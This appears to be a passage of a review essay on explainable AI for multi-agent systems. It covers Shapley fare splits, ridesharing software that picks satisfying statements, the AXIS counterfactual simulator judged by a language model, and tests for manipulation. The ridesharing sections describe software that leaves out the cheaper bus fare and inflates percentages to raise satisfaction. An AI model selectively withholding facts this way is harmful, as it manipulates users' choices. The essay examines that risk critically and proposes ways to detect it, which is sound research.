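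Cleo can't check that Ana and Ben also paid two-thirds. An auditor who sees all three fares could confirm it without telling any rider what the others paid.

### Making a split seem fair

The Shapley value in the last row of the table is a standard way to divide a cost or a gain. It averages the extra cost each rider adds over every order in which the riders could have joined the taxi. Suppose sharing would save Ana and Ben €6 as a pair, Ana and Cleo €6, and Ben and Cleo €3, and that all three together would save the sum, €15. The Shapley value then splits each pair's saving in half, so Ana saves 3 + 3 = €6, and Ben and Cleo each save 3 + 1.50 = €4.50.

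The halves are easier to accept than an average over six possible orders. In *Explainable Shapley-Based Allocation*, Nizri, Hazon and Azaria (2022) automated this kind of explanation by breaking a problem into simpler ones whose solutions look fair. In their experiment, 210 participants rated Shapley splits as significantly fairer with these explanations than with a general one. *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, a fuller version of the work, reports a similar result with 630 people, some of whom got no explanation. For the taxi, though, this explanation would need the savings of every pair, which reveal more about the other riders than the two-thirds rule does.

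Other evidence is less favourable to explanations. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) cites a 2019 experiment in which people found an allocation fairer when they could change it, but not when they got an explanation of the procedure and the result. Perceived fairness also doesn't show whether explanations help people judge an allocation. To test this, researchers could give some participants a wrong allocation with an equally neat explanation and count how many object.

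### Choosing what to tell a rider

In *Explaining Ridesharing*, Zar, Hazon and Azaria (2021) carried out part of Kraus and colleagues' proposal with software that tells passengers how a shared ride compares with a private taxi or public transport. They call the software a form of persuasive technology, meant to make people feel better about a ride they have already taken. It doesn't explain why the service grouped these passengers or how it split the fare, so it doesn't give an explanation in the sense used for other agents.

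Zar and colleagues first asked how a perfectly rational passenger would interpret missing information. Suppose she knows that the bus costs $2, $4, $6 or $8, each equally likely, and that the service wants her to think the bus is expensive but can't lie. If the service doesn't mention the fare, she might guess the average, $5. A service that knows the fare is $6 or $8 would therefore tell her. She can work this out, so she takes silence to mean $2 or $4, and her guess falls to $3. The service would then also reveal a $4 fare, so silence can only mean $2. They proved that an honest service gains nothing by hiding a price from such a passenger.

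The proof depends on the ban on lying. A later analysis, *Information Disclosure for Increasing User Satisfaction From a Shared Ride* (2023), found that if a service can lie but is penalized for it, some equilibria (stable outcomes) include false information.

Real passengers may not be so suspicious. Zar and colleagues ran four online experiments with 953 people. In two of them, participants played representatives of a ride service and picked the statements they thought would please a customer, and a small neural network learned from their choices. In the other two, people read about imaginary shared rides and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. They were significantly more satisfied with the statements the network selected than with the full facts or with randomly chosen statements.

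One of the rides took 13 minutes and cost $7.53.

| Full facts | The network's selection |
|---|---|
| A private taxi would have cost $13.83 and taken 12 minutes | The ride saved $6.30 over a private taxi |
| Public transport costs $2.50 and would have taken 26 minutes | A private taxi would have cost 83% more |
| | The ride saved 4 minutes over public transport |

The network left out the $2.50 fare. The "4 minutes" looks like a mistake, since the listed times differ by 13. The 83% describes the same $6.30 as the line above it, and the service could also have called this a 46% saving. Participants who chose statements for the service preferred percentages measured this way, and Zar and colleagues suspect they did so because the numbers are bigger.

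The comparison with full facts can't show whether people were happier because the bus fare was missing or because the software had done the subtraction for them. A third version could have settled this by presenting all the facts as differences, including the $5.03 the bus would have saved.

### Asking a simulator what would have happened

Unlike a fare, the way several agents affect one another on a road often has no known formula. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) introduced AXIS, a method for explaining such behaviour. It is unrelated to Zar and colleagues' software of the same name. AXIS uses counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened if something had been different.

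AXIS draws on a theory of how people choose causes. People tend to blame a crash on the driver being drunk rather than on the tree he hit, because he would probably have crashed in many similar situations even without that tree. AXIS looks for such causes by changing the situation and checking whether the action still happens.

1. A person asks a question, such as why a car changed lanes. Software turns the vehicles' recorded movements into text for a language model.
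2. The language model picks one of four queries. It can look up what a vehicle was doing at a given time, remove a vehicle, add one, or make a vehicle do something else.
3. For any change, a simulator replays the scene, and the other vehicles react to it. The software turns the result into text, including scores for things such as how quickly the car reached its destination.
4. The language model writes a provisional explanation and then picks another query. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if it decides that it knows enough.
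5. It writes a final explanation based on all the rounds.

In one scenario, vehicle 0 is driving in the right-hand lane towards a junction. Vehicle 1 cuts in from the left and brakes hard to turn right. Vehicle 0 moves to the left lane, while vehicle 2 waits at the junction. An example run on the question "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" included these queries:

- **What was vehicle 1 doing?** It was moving into vehicle 0's lane.
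- **What if vehicle 1 weren't there?** Vehicle 0 stays in its lane.
- **What if vehicle 0 had stayed in its lane?** The drive becomes slower and less safe.
- **What was vehicle 2 doing?** It was giving way, so it had no influence.

The final explanation was that vehicle 1 had blocked vehicle 0's path and slowed it down. Without the simulator, the language model GPT-4.1 gave a wrong reason, that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

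Because the other vehicles react, AXIS avoids the problem with the meeting-schedule explanations, which kept everyone else's choices fixed. It can still miss causes that work together. Suppose two slow cars block the lane, one behind the other. If the simulator removes either one, the other still blocks the lane and vehicle 0 still moves left, so neither car seems to matter. Only removing both would show the cause, but each removal query removes only one vehicle.

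The explanation also depends on the simulator. If vehicle 0 brakes more readily in the simulation than on the road, the language model may describe the simulation accurately and still be wrong about what the real vehicle would do.

### A language model as the judge

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios and 22 questions. Another language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, evaluated the explanations, and no people rated them. Claude scored each explanation for correctness against an expert's description of the scenario. It also rated whether the explanation was satisfying, complete, detailed enough and helpful for deciding when to trust the car, and the researchers combined these four ratings into a preference score. It then used the explanation to predict the car's goal and next manoeuvre, choosing from four options each time.

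The table compares explanations without and with AXIS. The last two columns convert the reported accuracies into numbers of questions.

| | Correctness (1 to 5) | Preference (1 to 5) | Goals predicted (of 22) | Manoeuvres predicted (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
| Llama 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
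| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

Correctness rose for all five models, but by less than two-thirds of a point, and the uncertainty in each average is about 0.3 points. Predictions of the goal improved for four models. Predictions of the next manoeuvre improved greatly for Llama, whose explanations without AXIS had made the judge less accurate than no explanation did. For the other four models together, correct predictions of the next manoeuvre fell from 52 to 49 out of 88.

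The way Gyevnár and colleagues chose explanations also favours AXIS. Each model wrote one explanation per question without the simulator but one per round with it, and the researchers say they reported the rounds that the judge had scored highest on correctness and preference combined. The 2025 version also gives average scores over all the rounds for each scenario. When scenarios are weighted by their number of questions, average correctness with AXIS is about 3.7 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.2 for Llama, almost the same as without it. The other three models still gain, though o4-mini gains less than half as much as in the table. These averages put AXIS at a disadvantage because they include the early rounds, when the language model knew little.

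The judge gave explanations low preference scores for leaving out exact times and distances, although the models had been instructed not to include raw data. In the 2025 version, the expert's description of one scenario wrongly has the car changing lanes to the left instead of the right.

AXIS was weakest when a vehicle behaved irrationally or was hidden from view, which are cases where an accident investigator would need help. In one scenario, a car stops as if to let others pass, then drives on and causes a collision. The language models mostly ignored such behaviour and never used the simulator to make a vehicle act irrationally.

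In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) tested explanations of joint behaviour on people. The agents had learned by trial and error and had no central controller. The researchers generated summaries of the order in which agents do tasks and when they cooperate, and answers to questions such as why an agent did not do something. People who received the summaries and explanations answered significantly more questions correctly and were more satisfied. These results don't show whether people would notice that the agents had made a poor decision.

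### When satisfaction becomes manipulation

With AXIS, explanations from GPT-4.1 and Llama scored higher for correctness but lower for preference. A service that chose between the explanations with and without AXIS by preference would often have picked the less accurate ones. The judge was a language model, and people might have rated the explanations differently, but a service that optimises satisfaction runs the same risk with people.

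Suppose the passenger who paid $7.53 takes the same ride 20 times a month. Taking the bus instead would save her about $100 a month but add more than four hours of travel. She might well prefer the shared ride, but she can't choose sensibly if the only alternative the service mentions is the private taxi. Leaving out the bus fare protects the service's business, which is a weaker reason than protecting Alice by leaving out her timetable. The service can still tell Bob that another passenger has to arrive by a fixed time, and that it is withholding the details for privacy.

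One way to detect manipulation is to tell people afterwards how the software chose the message and what it left out. If they are still satisfied and would make the same choice, the message probably did them no harm. If many feel tricked or switch to the bus, they were satisfied only because they didn't know this.

Researchers could also vary how good a deal the ride is. They would ask passengers beforehand how much they value time and money, then offer some a good deal by that standard and others a bad one. A helpful explanation should make people more likely to accept good deals and reject bad ones, while a manipulative one would raise acceptance of both, much as persuasive explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers from an AI.

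*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) suggests testing explanations by asking people to predict an agent's next action or its goal, or to identify what would have to change for it to act differently. It also suggests measuring how much explanations change people's behaviour. Manipulation can change behaviour too, so this measure is useful only if researchers know which change would be good for the person.

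When several people are involved, an auditor can also compare what the software told each of them. Suppose it tells Ana that she saved more than anyone else in the taxi, and Cleo that she paid the least. Both statements are true, but they would also be true if the software had used the Shapley value instead of the proportional rule, so neither explains the price. The two-thirds message would have to change if the software used a different rule.

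Kraus and colleagues also suggest letting people question the software to steer it towards what they want to know. A passenger could ask about the bus, and the service would have to tell her the fare is $2.50, even if knowing this made her less happy with the ride.
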